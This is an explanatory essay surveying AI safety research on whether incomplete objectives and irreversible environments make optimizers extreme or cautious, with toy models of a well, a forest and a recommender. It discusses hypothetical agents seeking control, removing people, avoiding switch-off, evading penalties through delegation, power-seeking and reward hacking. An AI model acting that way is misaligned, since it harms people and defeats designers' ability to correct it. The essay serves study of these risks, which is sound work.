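# Do irreversible and non-ergodic environments make learned optimizers conservative or extreme?

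## What is the disagreement, and what do its terms mean?

An optimizer is a system that chooses actions by how well they serve an objective. Its engineers nearly always leave things out of that objective. For example, a delivery robot's objective may count parcels and minutes but omit flower beds. Researchers in AI safety disagree about what happens to the things left out. Some expect a strong optimizer to ruin them. Others expect it to act cautiously, because it will be ignorant of much of the world and unable to undo many of its actions. The question involves control theory, the economics of irreversible investment and the theory of machine learning. It is harder to settle because several of its central words ("extreme", "cautious", "ergodic") have more than one meaning.

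### Russell's claim

The best-known statement of the worry that optimizers will be extreme comes from Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*. He writes that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compares this to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, who got what they asked for. The essay appeared on the website Edge in November 2014, in a discussion that began with Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a kind of religious mythology.

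The claim depends on a connection between the variables. If the flower beds had no bearing on delivery times, the robot's objective would give it no reason to touch them. But a path across the beds saves a few seconds, and an objective that contains nothing about flowers sets no point at which enough of them have gone. (A theorem on incomplete objectives makes this precise under stated conditions.)

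The word "often" is necessary in the sentence. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, observes that the claim is not obviously true as stated. It probably holds when the system maximizes or minimizes the variables in its objective, pushing them to values they would not reach naturally. It might not hold if those variables only need to take plausible values. But minimizing variance can be dangerous too, as the post's title indicates, even though it sounds like a modest aim.

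### The reply from ignorance

*AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Russell's sentence and calls it probably untrue in nearly every realistic scenario for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least roughly as capable as people across most tasks. According to the post, extreme values are likely only if the agent knows its environment perfectly.

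The post's example is an agent that maximizes paperclips and could use the whole solar system to do so. But the agent does not know all of physics, and a distant adversary might notice the plan's power output and destroy everything. If the agent counts every paperclip the universe might ever contain, it has a great deal to lose by starting too early. The post therefore expects a fair share of intelligent agents to gather knowledge and protect themselves first, and to make paperclips only from resources they can surely spare. The post also acknowledges that an agent might judge these dangers so improbable that it goes ahead anyway.

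In the comments, one reader objected that Russell's point is a straightforward claim from optimization theory which the post had not addressed, and that the post never asked whether the value of information would itself lead to extremes. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it decides, and it could be enormous for an agent with goals on a cosmic scale. Other comments suggest that such an agent might want to build a telescope from a sizable share of the Earth's resources to study distant parts of the universe, with some assurance that nobody could switch it off in the meantime. It might also find experiments on humans worth running. In both cases the agent would study before acting, as the post predicts, but the people affected would not consider its behavior moderate.

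The post's author called the objection fair and answered it in more detail. Russell's claim may well hold in classical optimization, where a solver can try any point x, in any order, without consequence. In the world, reaching some states makes others unreachable. If a black hole swallowed the Earth, no later choice would bring the Earth back. An agent can learn how good a state is by putting the world into that state or by building a model and consulting it. Trying states directly is a terrible way to search when many of them are irreversible. The author therefore expects a capable agent to build its model from a few safe trials while keeping its options open, and regards this as obvious in a worst-case analysis and plausible on average. Economists have studied a closely related problem, the case for waiting before an irreversible investment.

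The worst-case part of this answer is weaker than it sounds because, as another commenter noted, an agent can justify any course of action by imagining a powerful watcher who will punish every other course. Either haste or delay can be harmful, depending on the possible world, and which worlds matter depends on the probabilities the agent assigns to them.

The reply also leaves a gap in its case against Russell. His claim is about extreme values, while the reply argues that agents will prefer reversible states. The universe as a whole never returns exactly to an earlier state, so the author settles for local reversibility, such as being able to piece a broken glass back together. The author says that whether reversible actions keep omitted variables away from extremes is too fuzzy a question to say much about with conviction. In the comments, the author suspects that extreme values are more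 often irreversible than middling ones, but calls this the most handwavy part of the case. Counterexamples are easy to find in both directions. A fully open valve can be closed again, and two paints mixed in equal parts stay mixed.

### A well and a marsh

Suppose an agent runs a pump on a village well, and its objective is the amount of water it delivers. The villagers also love a marsh near the well. The marsh is an omitted variable, a feature of the world that people value but the agent's objective leaves out. The amount of water delivered is a proxy objective, an incomplete goal that stands in for what the villagers want.

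Each morning the agent can do one of three things:

- pump gently, for a reward of 1 and no risk;
- pump hard, for a reward of 2 and a 5% chance that the well caves in that night and never gives water again;
- spend the day digging a ditch, for a reward of 0. The ditch leads the marsh's stream into the well for good. Hard pumping then carries no risk, and the marsh dries out and does not recover.

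This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The 5% is a hazard rate, the chance of an irreversible collapse per unit of time.

To compare policies, the agent must add up rewards over an endless future, and it usually does this by discounting. A reward t days away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A steady reward of 1 a day is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Hard pumping is worth 2/(1 − 0.95γ), because the well survives each night with probability 0.95. Digging first and then pumping hard forever is worth 2γ/(1 − γ).

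| Policy | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | The marsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump gently every day | 2.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | stays wet |
| Pump hard every day | 3.8 | 13.8 | 33.6 | stays wet |
| Dig, then pump hard | 2.0 | 18.0 | 198.0 | dries for good |

If we ignore the ditch, the agent gambles with the well when γ is 0.9 and pumps gently when γ is 0.99. Gentle pumping is a conservative policy, meaning one that gives up some expected immediate reward to avoid irreversible or unfamiliar states. So far, the example supports a guess in *AGI is likely to be cautious* that a larger discount factor makes caution more likely.

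The caved-in well is an absorbing state, which is a state the process cannot leave. It is also a trap, because from there the agent can no longer reach good long-run reward. Once the ditch is dug, a sound well beside a dry marsh is also absorbing, since nothing brings the marsh back, but it is not a trap by the water count, which ranks it as the best state in the model. The transition probabilities alone determine whether a state is absorbing, but whether it is a trap also depends on the reward. A state can therefore be a trap for the villagers even if the agent gets high reward there.

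The table assumes an ideal optimizer that knows every probability and calculates without error. A learned optimizer is a trained system that selects actions by how well they serve an objective, and it can fall short of this ideal. For instance, it may underrate the risk of a well caving in because it has never seen that happen. Training can also produce a set of habits that scored well without comparing outcomes, and a policy like this is not an optimizer. The LessWrong post distinguishes these cases. Its author believes that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a reward, would teach caution in toy environments that punish boldness. The author also makes a stronger claim about AGI, that a sufficiently advanced agent would work out the need for caution by reasoning, without first being punished for boldness.

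### Two meanings of "ergodic"

Once a policy is fixed, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with set probabilities. The chain is ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and does not lock into a fixed cycle. A chain with a point of no return is therefore not ergodic. The village well is non-ergodic in this sense under every policy, because a cave-in is permanent.

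Economists and physicists also call a reward process non-ergodic if its average over many parallel runs differs from its average along one long run. For example, a gambler's wealth might double each time a fair coin lands heads and shrink by 60% each time it lands tails. The average wealth of a large group of such gamblers grows by 20% a toss, but a single gambler who keeps playing loses about 11% a toss in the long run and ends up with almost nothing.

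Neither property implies the other. The coin in that game is an ergodic chain, since heads and tails both keep recurring, but the wealth it drives is non-ergodic. Conversely, a landslide could bury the marsh without changing the well's yield. The chain would then permanently lose a state, but every run would still produce the same average amount of water. This second case matters more for omitted variables, because the loss doesn't affect what the agent is maximizing.

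### Three meanings of "extreme"

Russell's sentence is about omitted variables. An omitted variable takes an extreme value when it is at the limit of what is feasible, like the marsh once it is dry, or when it moves steadily towards that limit.

An action can also be extreme, as when the pump runs at full power or stands idle. This is extreme control, and we can infer little from it about the surroundings. The marsh stays wet with the pump at full power as long as nobody digs. Few people would call a pump that never runs reckless, though it is also at its limit.

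"Extreme" also has a geometric meaning. A policy may choose at random, for example by pumping gently on 70% of mornings and hard on the rest. Plotting every policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later days discounted, gives a shape with flat faces and corners. The corners, or extreme points, are policies that never randomize. Expected reward is linear over this shape, so in a finite MDP with known dynamics, some corner is always among the best policies. This does not support Russell, because pumping gently every day, the mildest plan in the table, is also a corner.

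So a theorem about corner solutions can be true even if the marsh is safe, and an experiment can show an agent acting less aggressively even as the marsh dries out.

### Careful with what?

With the ditch back in the model, the agent with γ at 0.99 drains the marsh instead of pumping gently, because digging is worth 198 to it and gentle pumping only 100. This agent would not risk the well, and it digs for the same reason. It values water in the distant future highly, and the ditch secures that water. The agent with γ at 0.5 gives the future little weight. It risks the well every day but leaves the marsh alone, because digging would take a day away from pumping. We can't tell from one invented village how common such cases are. But the example does show that caring about one's own future reward is different from caring about omitted variables, and that an agent that cares more about its future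 reward can take less care of those variables.

The agent's ignorance affects its choice only if it bears on the reward. Suppose the agent suspects that the marsh holds up the ground around the well, so that draining it might cause an immediate collapse. With γ at 0.99, it still digs unless it puts the chance of collapse at about 49.5% or more. If it can survey the ground first, it may well do so, as the LessWrong post predicts. But if the survey shows that the well is safe, the agent loses its only reason to spare the marsh.

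*AGI is likely to be cautious* accepts a version of this but says that the argument doesn't make human survival any more likely. An agent worried about having destroyed something useful could store human DNA, and human extinction would then be reversible for the agent's purposes. The paper predicts that the rush to turn everything into paperclips will come eventually, after the period of study.

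## Why would an incomplete objective push omitted variables to extremes?

The marsh in the village dries out because its water can serve the agent's objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a general model of this kind of competition for resources and proves two theorems about it. The model leaves out uncertainty and irreversibility, so it shows how far Russell's claim holds without them.

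### The model

The state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people value. People's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. The world can't supply unlimited amounts of everything, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

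The designers give the agent a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The others are the omitted variables. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute it includes. The agent moves the world along a continuous path through feasible states, and in the long run it raises the proxy as high as any feasible state allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this last requirement complete optimization. They assume nothing else about how the agent works.

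### The exchange argument

According to their Theorem 1, if the path settles at some state, every omitted variable is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose the path settles at a state s* in which some omitted variable k is still above its lower bound.

1. Lower k by a small amount. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on k, but the cost falls, so C is now strictly below zero.
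2. Since C is continuous, there is now room to raise some attribute in the proxy by a small amount without leaving the feasible set.
3. The proxy is now higher than it was at s*. So s* was not the best feasible state for the proxy, which contradicts complete optimization.

The proof doesn't use people's utility U, so the theorem shows that omitted attributes reach extreme values but not that this is harmful. Suppose people value the sum of four attributes, each with a lower bound of zero, and each unit of an attribute uses one unit of a shared budget of 20. An agent that maximizes two of the attributes drives the other two to zero, but the sum is still 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the result "may not even be suboptimal".

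### A recommender with four attributes

Their own example is a system that recommends content to users. People value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Let each attribute have a lower bound of zero.

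The best state for people has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. The proxy is then 10. The agent can raise the proxy by 41%, to 14.1, by setting revenue and engagement quality to √50, or about 7.07 each. This uses up the whole budget and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, so the total for people falls by 29%, to 14.1.

If the system starts with high diversity and well-being, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine, optimization helps at first. The table shows one possible path, in which the two attributes in the proxy stay equal to each other, as do the two omitted variables.

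| Each attribute in the proxy | Each omitted variable | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.36 | 3.08 | 12.7 | 18.9 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Much of the damage comes at the very end of optimization. At 90% of the highest possible proxy, people still have 18.9 of their 20. The last 1% of the proxy moves each omitted variable from 1 to 0 and takes almost 2 from people. In this example, the omitted variables reach their limits only if the agent pursues the last few percent of its objective, so the outcome depends heavily on whether complete optimization is realistic.

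### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which people can lose any amount of utility. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and are worth at least u to people must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. So if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns make this condition more likely to hold. For example, it holds under some technical assumptions if the utility an attribute adds per unit of cost falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

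The theorem is that the compactness condition holds if and only if, for every proxy of this kind, every omitted variable and every level u, complete optimization eventually brings utility down to u or lower, provided that the variable's lower bound is low enough. The main direction of the proof uses the exchange argument again. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy value among the feasible states worth at least u. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted variable a little and raise the proxy further. The new state has a higher proxy value than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. An agent that optimizes completely therefore also ends up in a state worth less than u.

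*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a two-variable example of an agent sacrificing a lot of what its proxy omits for a tiny gain in what it includes. People value happiness x plus beauty y, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If beauty can't fall below 0, the agent drives it to 0 and happiness reaches about 4.25, which is also the total. If the lower bound is −100 instead, happiness rises to 4.32 and the total falls to about −95.7. The agent gives up those extra 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because its objective gives beauty no weight.

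The recommender doesn't behave like this, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that it meets the conditions of Theorem 2. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up the budget instead of freeing more of it. The agent would stop at zero however low the bound was, so the example illustrates omitted variables falling to zero but not unlimited loss.

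Neth points out that compactness is also a poor test for harm. A lower bound can prevent harm. If beauty can't fall below 0, people who start at happiness 2 and beauty 2 have a total of 4 and end up slightly better off, at 4.25. Compactness also rules out every utility function that has a worst possible value, though people with such a function can be harmed too. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted variable is above its lower bound today and every feasible state that puts it at the bound is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that the agent will eventually leave people worse off than they started.

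Actual Balance seems the more useful condition, because it requires only a ranking of states and depends on a question people can answer, which here is whether the villagers would refuse any amount of water that the well could yield in exchange for the marsh. If they would, draining the marsh harms them. If not, the marsh may still be pushed to an extreme, but the villagers might accept the trade. Neither condition indicates how long the harm takes to occur.

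### Competition for resources

Both theorems depend on the assumption that C increases with every attribute. Lowering any omitted variable then frees part of the shared budget, which the agent can use to raise its proxy. This exchange argument fails for a variable that uses none of the budget, because the highest proxy value is compatible with any value of that variable. The variable might stay where it was or change as a by-product of something else. An omitted variable can even help the proxy. For example, the pumping agent has a reason to keep the walls of the well in good repair, although its objective doesn't include them. Because of these exceptions, Russell's claim needs the word "often".

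We can't determine from the theorems how many of the things people value compete with a given objective. We have some reason to expect the number to grow with the agent's abilities, because land, energy and attention have many uses, and a more capable agent will find more ways to turn one thing into another. In the village, for example, the marsh competes with the well only because the agent can dig a ditch.

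Adding every variable to the objective would not be enough to solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include everything people value but trade one thing against another at the wrong rates. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. The paper shows that when the feasible set is bounded, some proxy of this kind drives human value down to a given level or lower if and only if the frontier contains a state that bad. In the paper's restaurant example, the agent's objective increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the objective can still be highest in a state with no satisfaction.

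This proves that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues say, gives no probability of training one. They also stress that the outcome depends on the shape of the feasible set, and the recommender example shows this. If diversity and well-being each get a tenth of the weight of the other two attributes, they end at about 0.7 instead of 0. If the attributes instead used up a shared budget one for one, the same weights would leave both at zero.

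### Holding a quantity at a target

All these proxies reward more of something without limit. An agent could instead be given a fixed target. Stuart Armstrong's *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15, domination of the world's widget industry 10,000, and a takeover of the universe 10⁶⁰. A maximizer would favor the takeover. An agent with a target of 15 would seem safer, needing only efficient methods.

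Suppose its objective is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. If random events also affect production, the expected value of this objective splits into two parts:

E[−(v − 15)²] = −(E[v] − 15)² − Var(v)

The squared term on the right is the bias, which ordinary good management can bring to zero. After that, the agent can do better only by reducing the variance, which measures how far production strays from its average. Most factories operate with some variance, and reducing it to an unusually low level could mean building excess capacity, taking over suppliers and removing people who might get in the way. Armstrong notes that the square isn't essential, since any function that peaks at 15 will penalize spread around it. A reader of the post adds that almost any goal creates some of this pressure, because a rival AI, company or state might otherwise take over the world first.

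By this argument, the agent has a reason to seek control, but how much it seeks depends on the penalty for using it. Suppose production has a variance of 4 when the agent does nothing, and x units of control reduce it to 4/(1 + x). Each unit adds a penalty of c to the objective, so the agent minimizes 4/(1 + x) + cx. If c is 4 or more, it uses no control. If c is 1, it uses one unit and halves the variance. If c is 0.01, it uses 19 units and reduces the variance to 0.2. The amount grows without limit only as c approaches zero, so even a modest penalty can keep the agent from seeking much control.

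However, c includes only what lowers the agent's objective, and −(v − 15)² has no term for money, effort or other people's freedom. Control can therefore impose heavy losses on everyone else without lowering the agent's score. The agent has a reason to hold back only if seeking control might disturb production, for instance if a fight with a supplier could stop the factory. Designers could add a penalty for effort, but it would also have to cover any program the agent sets up to work on its behalf, or the agent could easily avoid the penalty by delegating.

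Trained systems can also miss a target for reasons unrelated to Armstrong's argument. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple text simulations lasting 100 steps. In one simulation, the model had to keep two quantities near their targets and lost reward if either went too high or too low. The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, but in some runs they then started to maximize one quantity and neglect the other. This lowered their reward, so they weren't exploiting a gap in the objective. These models are far weaker than current ones, but the experiment shows that a system can receive a bounded objective and still behave like an unbounded maximizer.

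### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the agent keep every omitted variable at its present value. If the designers build the proxy from U with those variables held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for people. Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and the two omitted variables at 5 each. The agent can raise revenue and quality to 5 each before the budget runs out, which brings the total from 12 to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recognize that it is hard to get an agent to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

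The other remedy is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because in the worst case the agent could wreck an omitted variable in the first instant for a tiny gain in its proxy. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it doesn't destroy resources without using them for the proxy. The designers can then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility per unit of extra cost. As long as the agent stays close to the starting state, a higher proxy will mean higher utility.

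In the recommender, the sensitivity of an attribute with value sᵢ is 1/(2sᵢ). In the first row of the table, revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the omitted variables about 0.07, so the designers have chosen the right proxy. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and optimizing the same proxy further does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining the remedies reaches the best state for people. In the combined method, the proxy at each step contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds everything else fixed.

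Neth objects that this requires designers to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and designers who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth's simpler suggestion is to stop the agent when things start getting worse, but people may notice too late or blame the wrong cause. The original remedy also has a timing problem. Its guarantee requires the agent to change the world slowly compared with how often people update its objective, so it doesn't protect the marsh if the marsh can dry out permanently between two updates.

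### Knowledge and freedom of movement

An agent can hardly optimize its proxy completely unless it knows, or eventually learns, how to reach the proxy's highest feasible level. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment fully and picks the best policy for a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, that policy is catastrophic, meaning it does worse than the best policy someone could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or the designers' wishes. To avoid this, the designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

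An ignorant agent is safe in this model because it is incompetent, not because it is cautious. Marklund and colleagues contrast an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent robot that has a random objective and rearranges the world. Training the first robot would remove the protection its incompetence provides. They also show that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces something valuable. The reply from ignorance, however, depends on a competent agent that holds back because it recognizes the limits of its knowledge.

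The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also depend on the agent being able to get from any feasible state to any other. In their model, it can lower each attribute to the smaller of its values in the two states and then raise whatever needs raising. Every state along the way is feasible, so the model has no traps. If the village well caves in, the agent can no longer approach the highest feasible amount of water, so complete optimization fails and neither theorem applies.

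A weaker form of the exchange argument can still hold, though. Suppose the agent gets the best state for its proxy among those it can still reach. An omitted variable can then stay above its lower bound only if the agent has no safe way to exchange it for more of the proxy. A point of no return might block the exchange, for instance if draining the marsh could bring down the well. But the exchange doesn't have to be reversible, because the agent never needs to refill the marsh and so loses nothing if the ditch is permanent.

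## Do points of no return make the best policy less extreme when the dynamics are known?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume that the agent can move freely between feasible states, and the reply from ignorance is an objection to assumptions of this kind. But the reply combines two obstacles, ignorance and irreversibility, which have different effects. For an agent that knows the dynamics, planning a whole sequence of choices is mathematically the same as solving one static problem, even if some choices are irreversible. In that problem, the agent optimizes how often it will take each action in each state.

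### Sequential choice as a static problem

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use this list to study what happens when an agent optimizes the wrong reward. Its technical name is the discounted occupancy measure. For a policy π, it has one entry for each state s and action a:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

A policy's occupancy measure has one entry for each state s and action a, which is the expected number of times that the agent takes a in s, with later times discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so it is linear in the occupancy measure.

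The entries can't take just any values. For every state s′, they must satisfy

Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ τ(s, a, s′) η(s, a)

The left side is the total discounted time the agent spends in s′. The right side adds the probability μ(s′) of starting there to the discounted arrivals from all states, where τ(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. In a finite MDP, these equations and the requirement that no entry is negative define a polytope, the flat-faced shape from the discussion of the village well. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which never randomize.

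The corners are deterministic because the occupancy measure of any policy that randomizes can be split into a weighted average of two others, one from a deterministic policy and one from a policy that randomizes less. Repeating the split eventually removes all the randomness.

This argument holds even if the agent cannot return to a state. An absorbing state changes the transition probabilities and therefore the shape of the polytope, but the faces stay flat and the corners still correspond to deterministic policies, so at least one deterministic policy is still optimal.

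### A forest that never grows back

Suppose an agent manages a forest. It earns 1 per step while the forest stands and 2 per step once the land is bare. The agent can clear the forest at any step, which leaves the land permanently bare from the next step on. The objective counts only income, not the forest itself.

Let c be the expected discounted number of clearings, which lies between 0 (never clear) and 1 (clear at once). With γ = 0.9, the discounted time adds up to 10 steps. The forest is standing for 10 − 9c of those steps and the land is bare for the other 9c, so the return is 10 + 9c. The polytope is a line segment, and the return increases with c along its whole length.

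| Policy | Time standing | Time cleared | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never clear | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Flip a coin at the start: clear at once or never | 5.5 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| Wait one step, then clear | 1.9 | 8.1 | 18.1 |
| Clear at once | 1 | 9 | 19 |

The agent clears the forest at the first opportunity. It would do so with any γ above zero, because every step of delay replaces a reward of 2 with a reward of 1.

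The agent would make the same choice if clearing were reversible. If it could replant the whole forest in a single step, the polytope would have more corners, but the best policy would still be to clear at once and never replant. Making an action irreversible removes some possible policies, and it changes the agent's choice only if the best policy was among them.

A point of no return sometimes makes the best policy less extreme. Suppose instead that cleared land pays 3 for one step, after which the soil washes away and the land pays nothing. With γ still at 0.9, clearing at once is worth 3.7 and never clearing is worth 10, so the agent leaves the forest alone. If it could replant immediately after each harvest, it would clear the forest every other step, for a return of about 19.5. The point of no return makes the agent conservative here only because its future income depends on the trees.

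### Corner policies and middling worlds

A corner policy can be mild, like gentle pumping at the well. Suppose the forest agent could choose each year to cut 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the trees, and that cutting 30% gives the highest lasting income. The rule "always cut 30%" is a corner policy because it never randomizes, but it keeps the forest at a medium size forever. Russell's claim still depends on the omitted variable competing with the reward.

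An explicit constraint can move the best policy away from the original corners. Suppose a regulator requires the forest to stand for at least 5.5 of the 10 discounted steps, in expectation. This rules out half of the line segment, and the best remaining point is the original midpoint, where c is 0.5. No policy that always takes the same action in a given state can reach that point, so the agent has to randomize.

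One way to mix is to flip a coin at the start and then either clear at once or never clear. Another is to clear with probability 1/11 at every step. The two policies have the same occupancy measure and the same return of 14.5, so they satisfy or violate the regulator's rule together. But the first leaves the forest standing forever in half of all cases, while the second is certain to destroy it eventually. A constraint on a discounted average can produce a moderate number even though every run ends with the forest either fully standing or destroyed, so a regulator who wants the forest to survive has to limit the probability of ever clearing it.

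### When more optimization starts to hurt

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues explain it geometrically. The true reward and the proxy each define a direction in which return rises fastest within the polytope, and the angle between these directions measures how much the rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

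Suppose training starts from a random policy in the interior of the polytope and follows the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and has to turn and follow the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. The true reward may fall after this turn, or after the turn at any later face.

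In the forest example, optimization fails in a more basic way. Suppose people value each step with the forest standing at 5 and each step with the land cleared at 2. A line segment has only two directions, and the true reward rises in the opposite direction to the proxy, so optimizing the proxy does harm from the start.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often true reward rises and then falls in small simulated environments: grids, a grid with a cliff, trees and MDPs with random transitions. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended each pair to create proxies at different distances from the true reward, and increased the optimization pressure step by step. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a drop in true reward. All these environments had terminal states, so points of no return don't prevent the effect, but the experiment had no reversible environments for comparison. Randomly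 drawn rewards also differ from the objectives that designers write, so the 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Short-sighted agents had slightly smaller drops than far-sighted ones, though the correlation with the discount factor was only 0.07.

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early if the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. In the interior, the proxy rises at its full rate per unit of distance moved, and it rises more slowly after each turn. Training should stop when the rate falls below sin θ times the full rate, because going further would make the policy worse under some reward function within angle θ of the proxy. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop once the proxy rises at less than half its full rate.

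In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop. But it is pessimistic, and it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. It also needs a correct upper limit for θ. If the designers underestimate the disagreement, the result can be as bad as if they had never stopped.

A newer method by Laidlaw and colleagues, summarized in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), keeps the agent close to a policy that people already trust. They define reward hacking as optimizing a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the trusted policy gets. Their method optimizes the proxy while restraining the agent's occupancy measure, and guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

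Occupancy measures are well suited to penalizing irreversible harm. An agent that clears the forest at once takes only one unusual action, but it then spends 9 of its 10 discounted steps in a state that a forest-keeping policy never visits. It would therefore incur a large penalty for unusual occupancy but only a small one for unusual actions.

### Keeping options open

So far, the reward has been fixed. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead fix the environment and ask what the best policies look like across many reward functions. They define the power of a state as the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

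POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest expected return the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave. The other leads to a junction, from which the agent can reach any one of three end states, also permanent. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one such number, and the power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

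Next, suppose the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future. The rewards it collects on the way then don't matter, so it goes to the final state with the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. In 6 of them, shutdown has the highest reward, so the agent chooses it. In the other 18, or three quarters, it goes to the junction.

Turner and colleagues prove their results by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes shutdown best, exchanging shutdown's reward with that of any of the three other end states makes the agent prefer the junction. Each exchange gives a different assignment, so the assignments favoring the junction outnumber the rest by three to one. Their general theorem covers an agent that maximizes average reward and chooses between two separate sets of final outcomes, which can include cycles that the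 agent repeats forever. If the larger set contains a relabeled copy of the smaller, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favor the larger set as favor the smaller.

With discounting, rewards along the way also matter, and the corresponding theorem requires symmetries that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy.

This is a kind of caution, since the agent avoids a dead end. But all four final states are points of no return, and the agent will end up in one of them whatever it does. It keeps its options open until it reaches the outcome it prefers, after which it has no reason to do so.

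The same limit applies to the paper's example of a robot in a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies will tend not to break the vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. But the robot may still break it later. If the vase is broken in half of the possible final states, then the best final state has a broken vase in half of the reward orderings, and in those cases the robot will break the vase to reach it.

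We also can't infer much from the majority about objectives that omit the vase. Such an objective gives the same reward whether the vase is whole or broken, but most of the objectives we get by shuffling its rewards among the states do depend on the vase. The theorem counts all of these, whereas Russell's claim is only about objectives that leave something out.

### Forks and one-way streets

Optimal agents don't generally move towards states with more power. Suppose a car on a one-way street can park at any of five places and later drive on, but can never turn back. The first place has the most power, because the car can still reach all the others from it. Yet it is the best place to stay in only one fifth of the possible orderings of the five places by reward. In the other four fifths, the best policy is to drive on, giving up the places the car passes.

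The theorem doesn't apply here because the choice is not a proper fork. A car that stays put for now can still reach everything that a car driving on can reach, so the two sets of outcomes overlap. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that seeking power is sometimes a detour for most reward functions. They expect proper forks to be fairly common in environments with irreversible actions. Shutdown is a clear case, since an agent that has shut down can't reach anything else. If randomness prevents every policy from guaranteeing a particular final state, the two sets may not match exactly, and Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to meet.

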